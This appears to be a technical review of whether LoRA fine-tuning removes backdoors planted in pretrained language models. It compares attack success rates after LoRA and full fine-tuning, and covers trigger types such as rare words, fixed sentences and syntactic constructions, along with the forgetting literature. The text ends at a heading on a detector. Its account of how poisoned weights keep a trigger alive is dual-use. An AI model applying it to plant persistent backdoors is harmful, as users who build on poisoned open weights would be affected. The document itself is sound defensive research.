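# Whether LoRA fine-tuning removes backdoors from language models

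## What a backdoor is and what a low-rank adapter changes

Most people who need a language model for a task download weights that somebody else has trained and continue training them on examples of that task, a step known as fine-tuning. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) tested what happens when someone has tampered with the downloaded weights. They trained BERT, a widely used language model at the time, so that nonsense words such as "cf" made it classify any film review as positive. They then fine-tuned all of its weights on ordinary labeled reviews, as an unsuspecting user would. The resulting classifier was right on 91.5% to 93.1% of normal reviews, depending on the poisoning method, compared with 92.9% for one built from untampered weights. But inserting "cf" into one negative review raised the model's confidence that the review was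 positive from 0.10% to 100%.

The imaginary user in that example updated every weight. Large models today are usually fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the downloaded weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The question is whether the trigger still works after LoRA training, and whether updating every weight is better at disabling it.

A backdoor is a behavior that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The trigger can be a rare word, a sentence, a writing style or a grammatical construction. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes the two standard measurements. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted; some papers on classifiers call it the "label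 flip rate". Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attacker needs clean accuracy to stay normal because people are unlikely to deploy a model that performs visibly badly.

A backdoored model's attack success rate (ASR) should be compared with a clean model's, not with zero. Testers measure ASR by adding the trigger to inputs whose true label is not the attacker's target, and even a clean model misclassifies some of these as the target. In the BERT experiment, the unpoisoned model's ASR was 4.2%, so a backdoored model whose ASR falls to 5% has probably lost its backdoor.

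Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, define a backdoor's "persistence" as the share of its initial attack success rate (ASR) that remains after later clean training. In one test, they used BadNet, the simplest poisoning method, which trains the model on a mixture of normal and triggered examples. The ASR fell from 100% to 70% after fine-tuning on clean sentiment data, so persistence was 70%.

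The attacker in these experiments acts once, before release, and has no control over what follows. Kurita and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the user's learning rate or optimizer. They consider attackers who have the user's actual dataset, which is plausible when it is public, and attackers who have only a stand-in from a similar task. BadNet reached 100% ASR with the real dataset but only 14.5% with IMDb film reviews as the stand-in, although Yelp and Amazon reviews worked as well as the real dataset. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026), which studies LoRA specifically, assumes that the attacker has only a stand-in.

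The user doesn't suspect a backdoor and does clean fine-tuning, which means training on data that contain neither the trigger nor the planted behavior. If this removes the backdoor, it does so by accident. Attackers pick rare triggers because a common word would set off the backdoor on unrelated text, where people would notice it and further training would overwrite it.

The subject here is a backdoor already in the base model when the user starts training. A backdoor can also arrive in a downloaded adapter, the small file that LoRA training produces, as *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) demonstrates.

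### What LoRA trains and what it leaves alone

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, consists mostly of weight matrices. Each one takes a vector x and computes Wx. Full fine-tuning may change every entry of every matrix. LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, instead replaces W with

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

and freezes W. Only A and B train. If W has d rows and d columns, then B is d by r and A is r by d. The number r is the rank, and it is small: AWS, Amazon's cloud service, advises its customers to start with 16. The constant α sets how heavily the addition counts, and the same guidance typically puts it at twice the rank, which makes the multiplier in front of BA equal to 2. At the start of training A holds random numbers and B holds zeros. The product BA is therefore zero, and the user begins from exactly the downloaded model, backdoor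 included.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size in models with several billion weights, has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, A and B each have 16 × 4096 = 65,536 entries, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the full count. In general, for a d by d matrix at rank r, LoRA trains 2dr numbers, compared with d² for full fine-tuning.

BA is itself a 4096 by 4096 matrix, so adding it can change every entry of W, not just 1% of them. The low rank limits the number of independent directions in which the adapter can act. A has 16 rows, and if an input vector is orthogonal to all of them, W′ gives the same output as W. For any other input, the adapter adds a correction that is a weighted sum of the 16 columns of B. So if the trigger appears in a layer's input as a direction orthogonal to the rows of A, the adapter on that layer does not change the trigger's effect there.

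Experiments described as LoRA vary considerably in which matrices get an adapter. A standard transformer layer has attention matrices, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP matrices, which process each position separately. Hu and colleagues put adapters only on attention matrices. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, the popular PEFT software library adapts only the query and value matrices, two of the four in attention, unless the user asks for every linear layer. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* guide also describes an option to train chosen layers in full alongside the adapter, such as a classifier's output layer. More recently, *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments from Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells fine-tuning, found that attention-only adapters learn worse than MLP adapters even with about the same number of trained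 weights.

After training, the user can merge the adapter by computing W′ once and storing it as an ordinary matrix, or keep the adapter as a separate file and load it with the base model. Hu and colleagues list it as an advantage that subtracting the addition gives back the original W, ready for a different adapter. But if the base model is poisoned, a separate adapter leaves the poisoned weights intact, and detaching it brings the backdoor back. A backdoor is suppressed if it stops working but returns when the adapter is detached or the model is trained a little further, and removed if it does not return. Either suppression or removal can produce a low ASR right after fine-tuning.

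Whether LoRA removes backdoors matters in practice because LoRA is so common. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, it cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and at rank 4 it shrank the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Lelle calls it the standard way to customize a language model and notes that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters. Tinker, the training service that Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* documents, offers LoRA rather than full fine-tuning. If LoRA training on clean data leaves backdoors in place, one poisoned set of open weights (weights anyone can download) could end up in many products whose makers used only clean data.

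### Four reasons a backdoor might survive

The oldest explanation is that LoRA has too few free parameters to undo what the attacker did. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, for LoRA and other parameter-efficient (PEFT) methods, which train a small set of weights. They had found cases such as a LLaMA model whose attack success rate (ASR) was near 100% after LoRA and 14% after full fine-tuning. If the explanation is right, ASR after clean training should fall as the rank goes up, and LoRA with a high enough rank should match full fine-tuning.

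The capacity explanation looks doubtful in terms of raw storage. Thinking Machines count about 3 million trained numbers in a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-weight Llama-3.1-8B, and cite earlier work estimating that neural networks store around 2 bits per parameter. A rank-16 adapter has more than 40 million trained numbers. A positive-or-negative label carries at most one bit, so a sentiment dataset of some tens of thousands of reviews would use only a small fraction of that storage. A rank-16 adapter can also hold a backdoor. Lelle planted one with 25 poisoned examples, reaching 100% ASR at about 95% clean accuracy. A better capacity argument is that a rank-16 addition cannot exactly cancel an attacker's changes to a matrix if those changes spread over many more than 16 independent directions. But removing the backdoor may not require exact cancellation, and Luong and Chen argue that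 low rank is not the main problem.

Reach is a different explanation, in which training never gets to the part of the model that contains the backdoor. The model runs on W′, which can differ from W everywhere, so the fact that LoRA freezes the poisoned weights explains little by itself. The explanation is stronger for layers without an adapter. Suppose the backdoor is in the MLP matrices and the user has kept the default query and value adapters. Then training doesn't change the poisoned matrices, and the adapters can only compensate for them from elsewhere in the model. This is plausible, because when Lelle traced a backdoor in a small Qwen model, it depended on the MLP matrices in the middle and later layers, and intervening on the value matrices did not meaningfully disrupt it. If this explanation is right, moving the adapters to the poisoned layers should lower ASR even at the same rank.

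Full fine-tuning also leaves some weights nearly unchanged, though the problem is milder than with LoRA. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, found that fine-tuning BERT changes the upper layers heavily and the first layers very little, so they trained the backdoor into the first layers. After full fine-tuning on clean film reviews, the backdoor's ASR was 56.5%, compared with 12.0% for BadNet in the same test.

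The signal explanation starts from the data instead of the adapter. Clean examples never contain the trigger, so the loss, the error score that training pushes down, is the same whether the backdoor is there or not. Kurita and colleagues write down what one step of clean training does to the backdoor. Let L_P be the loss on triggered examples, which is low while the backdoor works, let L_FT be the loss on the user's clean data, and let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Then, to first order,

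change in L_P ≈ −η (∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

where ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in weight space in which a loss rises fastest. If the two gradients point in opposed directions, the clean step weakens the backdoor. If they are at right angles, it does nothing to it, and if they agree, it makes the backdoor stronger. All forgetting under clean training depends on this overlap, that is, on the backdoor and the user's task happening to share weights. A rare trigger keeps the overlap small. The embedding of "cf", the vector that represents the word inside the model, gets almost no gradient from text in which "cf" never occurs.

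The argument also applies to full fine-tuning. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) made it for image and speech networks three years before LoRA existed: a backdoor uses neurons that stay at zero on clean inputs, and gradient descent does not change the weights of a neuron that no training input activates. *BAN* (2024), a paper on backdoor detection, also argues that clean fine-tuning is weak because it never activates the backdoor. The measurements in *Fine-Pruning* only partly fit this argument. Clean fine-tuning lowered the success rate of a traffic-sign backdoor only from 99.1% to 92.1%, much as predicted, but it lowered a speech backdoor's from 77% to 43.5% and a face-recognition backdoor's from 100% to zero. *Fine-Pruning* also tested backdoors forced onto neurons that clean inputs do activate. This made the traffic-sign backdoor far easier to remove (89.9% down to 41.9%)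 but the speech backdoor no easier. The explanation based on inactive neurons is therefore too simple as a general rule, even if the gradient formula behind it is sound.

If lack of signal were the only reason fine-tuning fails to remove a backdoor, LoRA and full fine-tuning should fail about equally, and only training data that somehow activate the backdoor should help. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye et al., 2026) shows that the adapter's update is approximately the full fine-tuning gradient compressed through a small matrix, and compression cannot add information about the trigger that the gradient lacks. Capacity, reach or the remaining explanation, size, must therefore account for any consistent gap between the two methods.

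The size explanation is that the update may be too small to outweigh the backdoor. Luong and Chen measure size with the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value and the most it can stretch any input vector. In BERT and RoBERTa, they find that the LoRA update has a far smaller spectral norm than the pretrained weights across layers. If size is what matters, a larger update should lower ASR even when the rank, layers and data stay the same. The update's small size might also explain why a model forgets less of its ordinary skills with LoRA.

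Full fine-tuning offers some fairly direct evidence that the size of the weight change matters. Kurita and colleagues fine-tuned their BadNet-poisoned BERT at a learning rate of 0.00002 and found an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. Li and colleagues used the same type of model, dataset, batch size and number of passes, but a learning rate of 0.0001, and found an ASR of 12.0% for BadNet, compared with 8.9% for an unpoisoned model in their setup. The two teams used separate implementations, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Still, both trained every weight on trigger-free data, and the obvious difference is that Li and colleagues' learning rate was five times as high.

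Differences in learning rate complicate comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning. In experiments by Thinking Machines, the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The company's *LoRA Primer* warns that people often reuse their full fine-tuning rate and conclude that LoRA works poorly. If a test of backdoor removal does the same, the LoRA update will be smaller as well as lower in rank.

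## How much LoRA and full fine-tuning forget of ordinary skills

Fine-tuning often damages skills a model learned earlier. A model trained further on code, for example, gets worse at common-sense questions. A backdoor is also learned before the user starts fine-tuning, so if LoRA does less of this damage than full fine-tuning, it may also leave a backdoor more intact. That inference depends on whether LoRA causes less forgetting, and on whether the loss of ordinary skills predicts the loss of a backdoor.

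The usual source for the first claim is *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024). They trained Llama-2-7B (7 billion weights) on code and on mathematics, using both instruction tuning and continued pretraining for each subject. Instruction tuning used 73 million tokens (word pieces) of programming questions with answers, or 103 million tokens of solved math problems, for up to 16 passes through the data. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of raw Python files or mathematical web pages. The LoRA runs had adapters on every attention and MLP matrix, at ranks 16, 64 and 256, with α set to twice the rank.

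To measure forgetting, they averaged accuracy on three multiple-choice tests that had nothing to do with the training data: HellaSwag (pick the plausible continuation), WinoGrande (work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to) and ARC-Challenge (grade-school science). Guessing would score about 0.33 on this average, and the least damaged models scored about 0.65. After the longest training runs the scores were:

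| Training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 | LoRA, rank 64 | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, instruction tuning | 0.414 | 0.517 | 0.509 | 0.609 |
| Code, continued pretraining | 0.545 | 0.617 | 0.626 | 0.635 |
| Math, instruction tuning | 0.559 | 0.567 | 0.568 | 0.596 |
| Math, continued pretraining | 0.618 | 0.616 | 0.627 | 0.637 |

Full fine-tuning on code caused much more forgetting than LoRA did at any rank. When the models were trained on math, LoRA at rank 256 caused about as much forgetting as full fine-tuning.

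Biderman and colleagues point out that a model that changes less will forget less, so it is fairer to compare models that have learned equally well. In code instruction tuning, LoRA still forgot less on this comparison. At rank 256, it solved 49.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, after four passes through the data, and its forgetting score was 0.631 (a lower score means more forgetting). Full fine-tuning needed eight passes to reach 49.7%, and its forgetting score was then 0.446.

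In continued pretraining on code, most of the gap in forgetting disappears when LoRA and full fine-tuning are compared at similar HumanEval scores. LoRA at rank 256 ended at 22.4% on HumanEval with a forgetting score of 0.617. Full fine-tuning reached 21.8% after 4 billion tokens, with a forgetting score of 0.599. That is a difference of 0.018 in forgetting, compared with 0.072 at the end of training. In math instruction tuning, full fine-tuning did slightly better than LoRA at the same forgetting score of 0.599, solving 64.1% of the test problems compared with 62.5% for rank 256.

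Tülu-v2-mix is a broad mixture of chat, science, math and code that is closer to what most users train on. After two passes over it, full fine-tuning had forgotten slightly less than LoRA, scoring 0.660 against LoRA's 0.649 to 0.653. Full fine-tuning forgot more than LoRA only with longer training, and by the sixth pass it scored 0.621 against LoRA's 0.629 to 0.657.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, asked whether the two methods change the weights in the same way when they reach the same accuracy. They compared the singular value decompositions of the weight matrices, which write each matrix as a sum of simple terms. Each term takes the part of the input that lies along one direction, multiplies it by a number (the singular value) and sends it out along one direction in the output. The terms with the largest singular values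 contribute most to what the matrix does.

The test for intruder dimensions compares each of the ten strongest directions of a fine-tuned matrix with every direction of the original matrix. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A direction whose best match falls below a threshold such as 0.5 counts as a new direction, or intruder dimension. Intruder dimensions almost never appeared among the top ten directions of fully fine-tuned models, but they did appear in LoRA models at ranks up to 256 in Llama-2-7B, though not in a math model at rank 2048.

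They then measured forgetting at equal accuracy, mostly on RoBERTa, a smaller language model, which they fine-tuned on six classification tasks. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, full fine-tuning scored 87.5% and LoRA scored between 86.8% and 87.4%, depending on rank. LoRA still forgot less on all six tasks, measured by how well the model predicted hidden words in its original training text after fine-tuning. So learning less doesn't fully explain why LoRA forgets less.

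But this result depends on the settings. When Shuttleworth and colleagues raised the learning rate of a rank-8 adapter on MNLI, final accuracy stayed about the same, but the number of intruder dimensions and the amount of forgetting increased. At the highest rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning, though they varied the learning rate only for LoRA and kept full fine-tuning at 0.00001. When they fixed α at 8 instead of twice the rank, intruder dimensions appeared at every rank, and forgetting got worse at similar task accuracy. In training on six tasks in a row, high-rank adapters with α at 8 lost more of the earlier tasks than full fine-tuning did.

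The intruder dimensions seem to cause the forgetting. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on math at rank 256, the researchers shrank the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its size. This reduced forgetting by a third and math accuracy by 0.1%. In RoBERTa, shrinking original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out how strong an adapter must be before an intruder dimension appears. Suppose the user multiplies a trained adapter by a number s. Their formula puts the critical value at

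s* = θ / (γ σ₁(BA))

where γ is the usual multiplier α/r, σ₁(BA) is the spectral norm of the adapter's product, and θ is a threshold for that layer, which they compute from the original weights alone. If s* is below 1, the adapter has crossed the threshold as trained. The prediction was within a factor of two on 82% of 9,840 layer tests. That is less impressive than it sounds, because simply giving every layer the median measured threshold of its adapter does as well (83%). The formula is more useful for telling which layers have intruder dimensions, which the median cannot do at all.

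Two of Xie and Alanwar's findings bear on the size explanation for backdoor survival. First, the same training recipe can affect models very differently. With rank-256 adapters trained on math, 91% of the layers in Mistral-7B had intruder dimensions, compared with none in OLMo-2-7B. Second, the total size of an update is a poor guide to how much it makes a model forget. Among updates of equal norm, layers above the threshold accounted for up to 240 times as much forgetting as layers below it. Full fine-tuning stayed far below the threshold in every layer because it spreads its update over so many directions. A LoRA update can therefore be smaller overall than a full one and still cause more forgetting if it concentrates on a few directions.

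Results from training on several tasks in sequence conflict. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA with α at twice the rank forgot earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did, and fastest at low ranks, because each task added its own intruder dimensions. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for BERT, with average forgetting of 19.9% for full fine-tuning and 0.6% for LoRA. However, the LoRA models finished with lower average accuracy (59.5% against 64.5%) despite forgetting almost nothing, so they must have learned less to begin with.

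### When LoRA learns as much as full fine-tuning

Comparing LoRA and full fine-tuning at equal learning requires settings where LoRA can learn as much as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines looked for such settings by training Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, searching for the best learning rate separately in each condition. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning improved at nearly the same pace. Lower-rank LoRA kept up at first but then fell behind, and it did so sooner at lower ranks. The company attributes this to the adapter running out of capacity.

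The Llama-2 results partly fit a rough estimate of how much an adapter can store. Thinking Machines put the information in a typical text dataset at no more than about 1 bit per token. A rank-256 adapter on every matrix of Llama-2-7B has about 640 million trained numbers, which can store 1.3 billion bits at 2 bits each. That is more than enough for 73 million tokens of programming questions but far too little for 20 billion tokens of Python. Consistent with this, rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on the questions and fell short on the Python files (22.4% against 26.3% on HumanEval). The estimate works less well at rank 16. An adapter of that rank can store about 80 million bits, which should be just enough for the programming questions, but after four passes over them it solved only 35.8% of HumanEval, compared with 47.0% for full fine-tuning.

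The choice of layers matters too. In the company's tests, adding attention adapters to a model that already had MLP adapters brought no further benefit. A large batch size (the number of examples per step) hurt LoRA's performance more than full fine-tuning's, and a higher rank did not help. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from a score for each answer instead of from example text, even rank 1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning. Each answer provides very little information, perhaps one bit, so a tiny adapter has more than enough capacity.

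### Why a shared learning rate misleads

All of this assumes a suitable learning rate for each method, and the suitable rates are far apart. The gradients show why. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix and η the learning rate. Under plain gradient descent, the first step of full fine-tuning changes the matrix by −ηG. Because B starts at zero, the first step of LoRA changes it by

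−η (α/r)² G AᵀA

as Shuttleworth and colleagues derive. Take a 4096 by 4096 matrix, rank 16, α = 32, and random starting values in A with variance 1/4096. On average, the first LoRA step then lowers the loss by (32/16)² × 16/4096 = 1/64 as much as a full step at the same learning rate.

Most people train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step, so the gap between the best learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning is smaller in practice. Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning across 14 Llama and Qwen models. For runs of under about 100 steps, the company suggests a factor of 15, based on preliminary evidence. LoRA's B matrix is still close to zero at that stage, so changes to its A matrix have almost no effect on the model.

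The tenfold gap comes from the usual way of setting up LoRA, not from low-rank training itself. In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) reversed the usual starting values, making B random and A zero, and replaced the multiplier α/r with 1. LoRA then had the same best learning rate as full fine-tuning on a 1-billion-weight Llama model. They also show that with the usual starting values and a constant multiplier, quadrupling the rank halves the best learning rate. An experimenter who raises the rank to test whether capacity matters may therefore also change the size of the update, depending on how the software sets the multiplier.

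LoRA's performance also drops more than full fine-tuning's when the learning rate is wrong. In more than 3,000 experiments, He and colleagues found LoRA and its variants more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting, and *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports a similar result when comparing learning rate with batch size. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA and full fine-tuning on a classifier for unsafe prompts. The experimenters followed the tenfold rule and fixed the rates in advance, at 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning scored 2.06 percentage points higher, but both rates turned out to be four times too high. That error lowered LoRA's score on the validation data by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by 0.2, so it could account for the whole difference.

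When both methods use the same learning rate, LoRA usually trains the model more weakly, so it will seem to preserve old knowledge well. In continued pretraining on code, Biderman and colleagues used a rate of 0.00001 for both methods, although their own advice for instruction tuning is to set LoRA's rate about ten times higher. Some of the gap between 0.545 and 0.617 reported above may come from that choice. Their instruction-tuning runs used higher rates for LoRA, so its advantage there needs another explanation.

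Comparing LoRA and full fine-tuning at the learning rate where each learns the most can be misleading, because that rate may also cause the most forgetting. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, therefore kept the results from every learning rate they tried, including intermediate checkpoints, and plotted learning against forgetting. For every LoRA checkpoint, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much, provided that full fine-tuning used the same optimizer as the original pretraining. When they kept only the best rate for learning, they got the older result that LoRA learns less and forgets less. Full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less if its learning rate is lowered.

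This is good evidence against the idea that low rank protects old knowledge better than a gentler full update would, but the evidence is weaker for large models trained on code, where LoRA's advantage was greatest. Liu, Wang and Zhang tested code only on GPT-2-small. Their experiment on a 7-billion-weight model used math, where Biderman and colleagues had already found full fine-tuning slightly better.

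Two other comparisons found little difference in forgetting. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), LoRA on all layers and full fine-tuning forgot about equally, perhaps because the models could already translate well and needed to change little. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), a small Qwen model learned 168 new answers on MMLU, a general knowledge test, with each method, and forgot 176 old ones with LoRA and 188 with full fine-tuning. On medical questions, it forgot slightly more with LoRA (286) than with full fine-tuning (264). The equal learning is surprising because the experiment used plain gradient descent with the same learning rate for both methods, and by the calculation above, LoRA should then have learned much more slowly.

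### What would have to hold for backdoors

None of these experiments involved a backdoor. To see when their results would carry over, it helps to write forgetting as a formula. Liu, Wang and Zhang start from the fact that pretraining ends close to a minimum of the pretraining loss, where the gradient is roughly zero. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a small amount Δ, the loss on the old data rises by about

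½ Δᵀ H Δ

where H is the curvature of that loss, which describes how steeply it rises in each direction. Halving the whole update cuts forgetting to a quarter. Turning the update toward a flatter direction also reduces it.

The same reasoning applies to the loss on triggered inputs. A successful attacker has pushed that loss close to its minimum too, so the damage to the backdoor is about ½ Δᵀ H_P Δ, where H_P is the curvature of the loss on triggered inputs. Kurita and colleagues' single-step formula includes only the gradient term, which is nearly zero there, but over a whole training run the curvature term can dominate.

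Ordinary forgetting predicts backdoor removal only if updates that do more damage under H also do more damage under H_P. This is most plausible when updates differ in overall size. A higher learning rate makes Δ larger in every direction, so it should weaken general skills and backdoors together, and later experiments on sleeper agents find that the learning rate matters. The condition need not hold when updates differ in direction, as low-rank and full updates can, because H averages over text of every kind while H_P depends only on inputs that contain the trigger. For example, sixteen passes through a set of programming questions can severely damage a model's common sense but barely change the embedding of a rare trigger such as "cf".

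The prediction can also fail in the other direction. Fine-tuning a poisoned sentiment model on clean film reviews trains the same output that the backdoor changes, so it could weaken the backdoor while leaving scores on science questions almost unchanged. In the Llama-2 experiments, by contrast, the forgetting tests had little to do with the training data.

The two scores also measure different things. A benchmark average covers thousands of questions, and the model is close to undecided on many of them, so the average tends to fall gradually. Attack success rate (ASR) counts only whether the model gives the attacker's output, not how confidently. The poisoned BERT model gave its false label with essentially 100% confidence, so fine-tuning could weaken the backdoor considerably before ASR moved. If benchmark scores drop slightly and ASR stays the same, the backdoor could be nearly intact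 or close to failing.

A direct test would measure benchmark scores and ASR in the same runs, over a range of learning rates and ranks. It would then compare LoRA and full fine-tuning runs that lost the same amount of general skill. If those runs also have the same ASR, LoRA preserves backdoors only because it changes the model less, and a higher learning rate should fix that. If ASR is higher after LoRA, the cause must be which directions or layers the adapter can change.

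## Poisoned text classifiers: LoRA against full fine-tuning

The most cited direct comparison on backdoored models is the 2024 experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who proposed the capacity explanation. They poisoned BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned each on clean data using several methods, and measured how often the trigger still worked.

The clean data came from three tasks: classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2), doing the same for customer reviews of products (CR), and judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). In the main version of the experiment, the attacker had only a stand-in (proxy) dataset for each task: IMDb film reviews for SST-2, MR film reviews for CR, and SST-2 for CoLA. The last pairing is odd because sentiment and grammaticality tasks have little in common beyond having two labels each.

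The triggers were a rare word, "mn", a fixed sentence, "I watched this 3D movie", and a syntactic trigger, for which the attacker rewrites the input to fit a chosen grammatical construction. All the poisoned examples were "clean-label", meaning that the attacker put triggers only into examples that already had the target label, so all the labels were correct. Full fine-tuning on 800 to 1,500 of these examples gave an attack success rate (ASR) above 95% in every case.

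After clean fine-tuning, the ASRs (in percent) were:

| Model and trigger | SST-2, full | SST-2, LoRA | CR, full | CR, LoRA | CoLA, full | CoLA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, rare word | 77.6 | 99.7 | 43.2 | 92.6 | 99.6 | 100 |
| BERT, fixed sentence | 68.2 | 100 | 27.7 | 84.2 | 100 | 100 |
| BERT, syntactic | 67.9 | 79.3 | 88.9 | 97.2 | 24.0 | 16.5 |
| RoBERTa, rare word | 13.8 | 99.7 | 46.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100 |
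| RoBERTa, fixed sentence | 9.4 | 87.1 | 20.3 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 99.8 |
| RoBERTa, syntactic | 58.5 | 71.1 | 83.0 | 94.1 | 30.2 | 35.4 |
| LLaMA, rare word | 33.7 | 100 | 99.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LLaMA, fixed sentence | 14.2 | 100 | 90.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LLaMA, syntactic | 47.2 | 70.9 | 90.9 | 97.3 | 60.9 | 74.8 |

LoRA left a higher attack success rate (ASR) than full fine-tuning in 23 of the 27 pairings, the same ASR in three, and a lower one in one. The gap depended heavily on the trigger. On SST-2, the rare-word and fixed-sentence triggers had an average ASR of 36% after full fine-tuning and 98% after LoRA. The syntactic trigger averaged 58% after full fine-tuning and 74% after LoRA.

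Zhao and colleagues suggest that the syntactic trigger is weaker because ordinary training sentences may contain the same construction. Clean training would then pair the trigger with correct labels, which never happens with a rare word. This fits the LoRA results on SST-2, where the syntactic trigger has the three lowest ASRs. But it doesn't fit full fine-tuning of RoBERTa and LLaMA, which removed the syntactic backdoor less well than the other two backdoors.

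Part of the reason may be that rewriting a sentence makes it harder to classify, whether or not the model has a backdoor. SCPD, one of the defenses in the same experiment, rewrites every input into a fixed syntactic form, and it cut the fully fine-tuned models' accuracy on normal SST-2 sentences from 92–96% to 81–84%. A clean model would therefore probably misclassify a fair number of inputs with the syntactic trigger too.

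### Where full fine-tuning failed as well

Full fine-tuning left LLaMA's backdoors almost untouched on CR, with ASRs of 90% to 100%, possibly because the model had less to learn there than on SST-2. Luong and Chen built poisoned models by a similar recipe and tested them before any clean fine-tuning. Their LLaMA models classified only 50% to 51% of SST-2 sentences correctly, no better than guessing, but 75% to 86% of CR reviews. Full fine-tuning therefore had to change LLaMA more for SST-2, which may have damaged the backdoor.

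This can't fully explain the results. BERT also started with higher accuracy on CR than on SST-2, yet full fine-tuning removed more of its word and sentence backdoors on CR. And if the LLaMA models in the two papers were alike, LoRA raised accuracy on SST-2 from about 50% to 96%, but the trigger still worked every time.

On CoLA, the rare-word and fixed-sentence triggers kept ASRs of 98% to 100% with both methods. These figures are hard to interpret because the attacker's target was label 0, which in CoLA means "ungrammatical". Inserting "mn" into a grammatical sentence makes it ungrammatical, so even a clean classifier should often give the attacker's answer. The syntactic trigger, which should leave most sentences grammatical, had much lower ASRs on BERT and RoBERTa.

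Still, the backdoor probably explains some of the CoLA result. Luong and Chen fine-tuned BERT with three variants of LoRA. The resulting models reached about 82% accuracy on CoLA, but the rare word's ASR was only 57% to 64%, so a decent grammar classifier does not reject every sentence that contains "mn". Without the ASR of a clean model for comparison, the CoLA results are weak evidence about whether either method removes backdoors.

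### When the attacker has the user's data

In a second version of the experiment, Zhao and colleagues poisoned the models on the user's own dataset instead of a proxy. After LoRA fine-tuning, ASR on SST-2 was about 98% or more in all nine combinations of model and trigger. After full fine-tuning, ASR was higher than in the proxy version in eight of the nine. The largest increase was for LLaMA with the fixed sentence, from 14.2% to 99.7%. The most striking contrast in the main table, 14% after full fine-tuning against 100% after LoRA, therefore disappears if the attacker has the user's data.

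Zhao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is less likely to overwrite a backdoor when the data do not shift. A plausible reason is that a model already trained on the user's data starts with a low loss on them, so the gradients are small and the weights move little. BERT with the rare word is an exception, since its ASR after full fine-tuning was lower with the user's data (45.8%) than with the proxy (77.6%).

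The pattern also appeared on AG News, a task with more than two labels in which the model classifies news stories by topic. When the attacker had the user's data, BERT's ASR for the rare word was 45.7% after full fine-tuning and 99.5% after LoRA. For the fixed sentence, it was 48.3% and 99.8%. Both methods failed against the syntactic trigger, with an ASR of 94.6% after full fine-tuning and 99.2% after LoRA.

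### Does training more weights help?

The experiment also included three methods that train extra input vectors, which the model processes as if they were words. Prompt-tuning trains these vectors directly. P-tuning v1 produces them with a small trained network, and P-tuning v2 adds trained vectors at every layer instead of only at the input.

P-tuning v2 removed more of the backdoor than v1. On SST-2 with proxy data, RoBERTa's average ASR over the three triggers was 58.8% with v2 and 90.4% with v1. ASR was lower with v2 in all 12 comparisons on SST-2 and CR, although some differences were tiny. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to v2's larger number of trained weights, which fits the capacity explanation.

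P-tuning v2 also acts directly on every layer, which would explain the result equally well. Neither explanation easily accounts for LoRA's results, though. LoRA adapters normally sit in every layer too, and in the rare-word test RoBERTa was slightly more accurate on SST-2 with LoRA (95.7%) than with P-tuning v2 (94.7%). Yet the attack success rate was 99.7% with LoRA and 43.8% with P-tuning v2.

### PSIM, a detector that relies on the backdoor surviving

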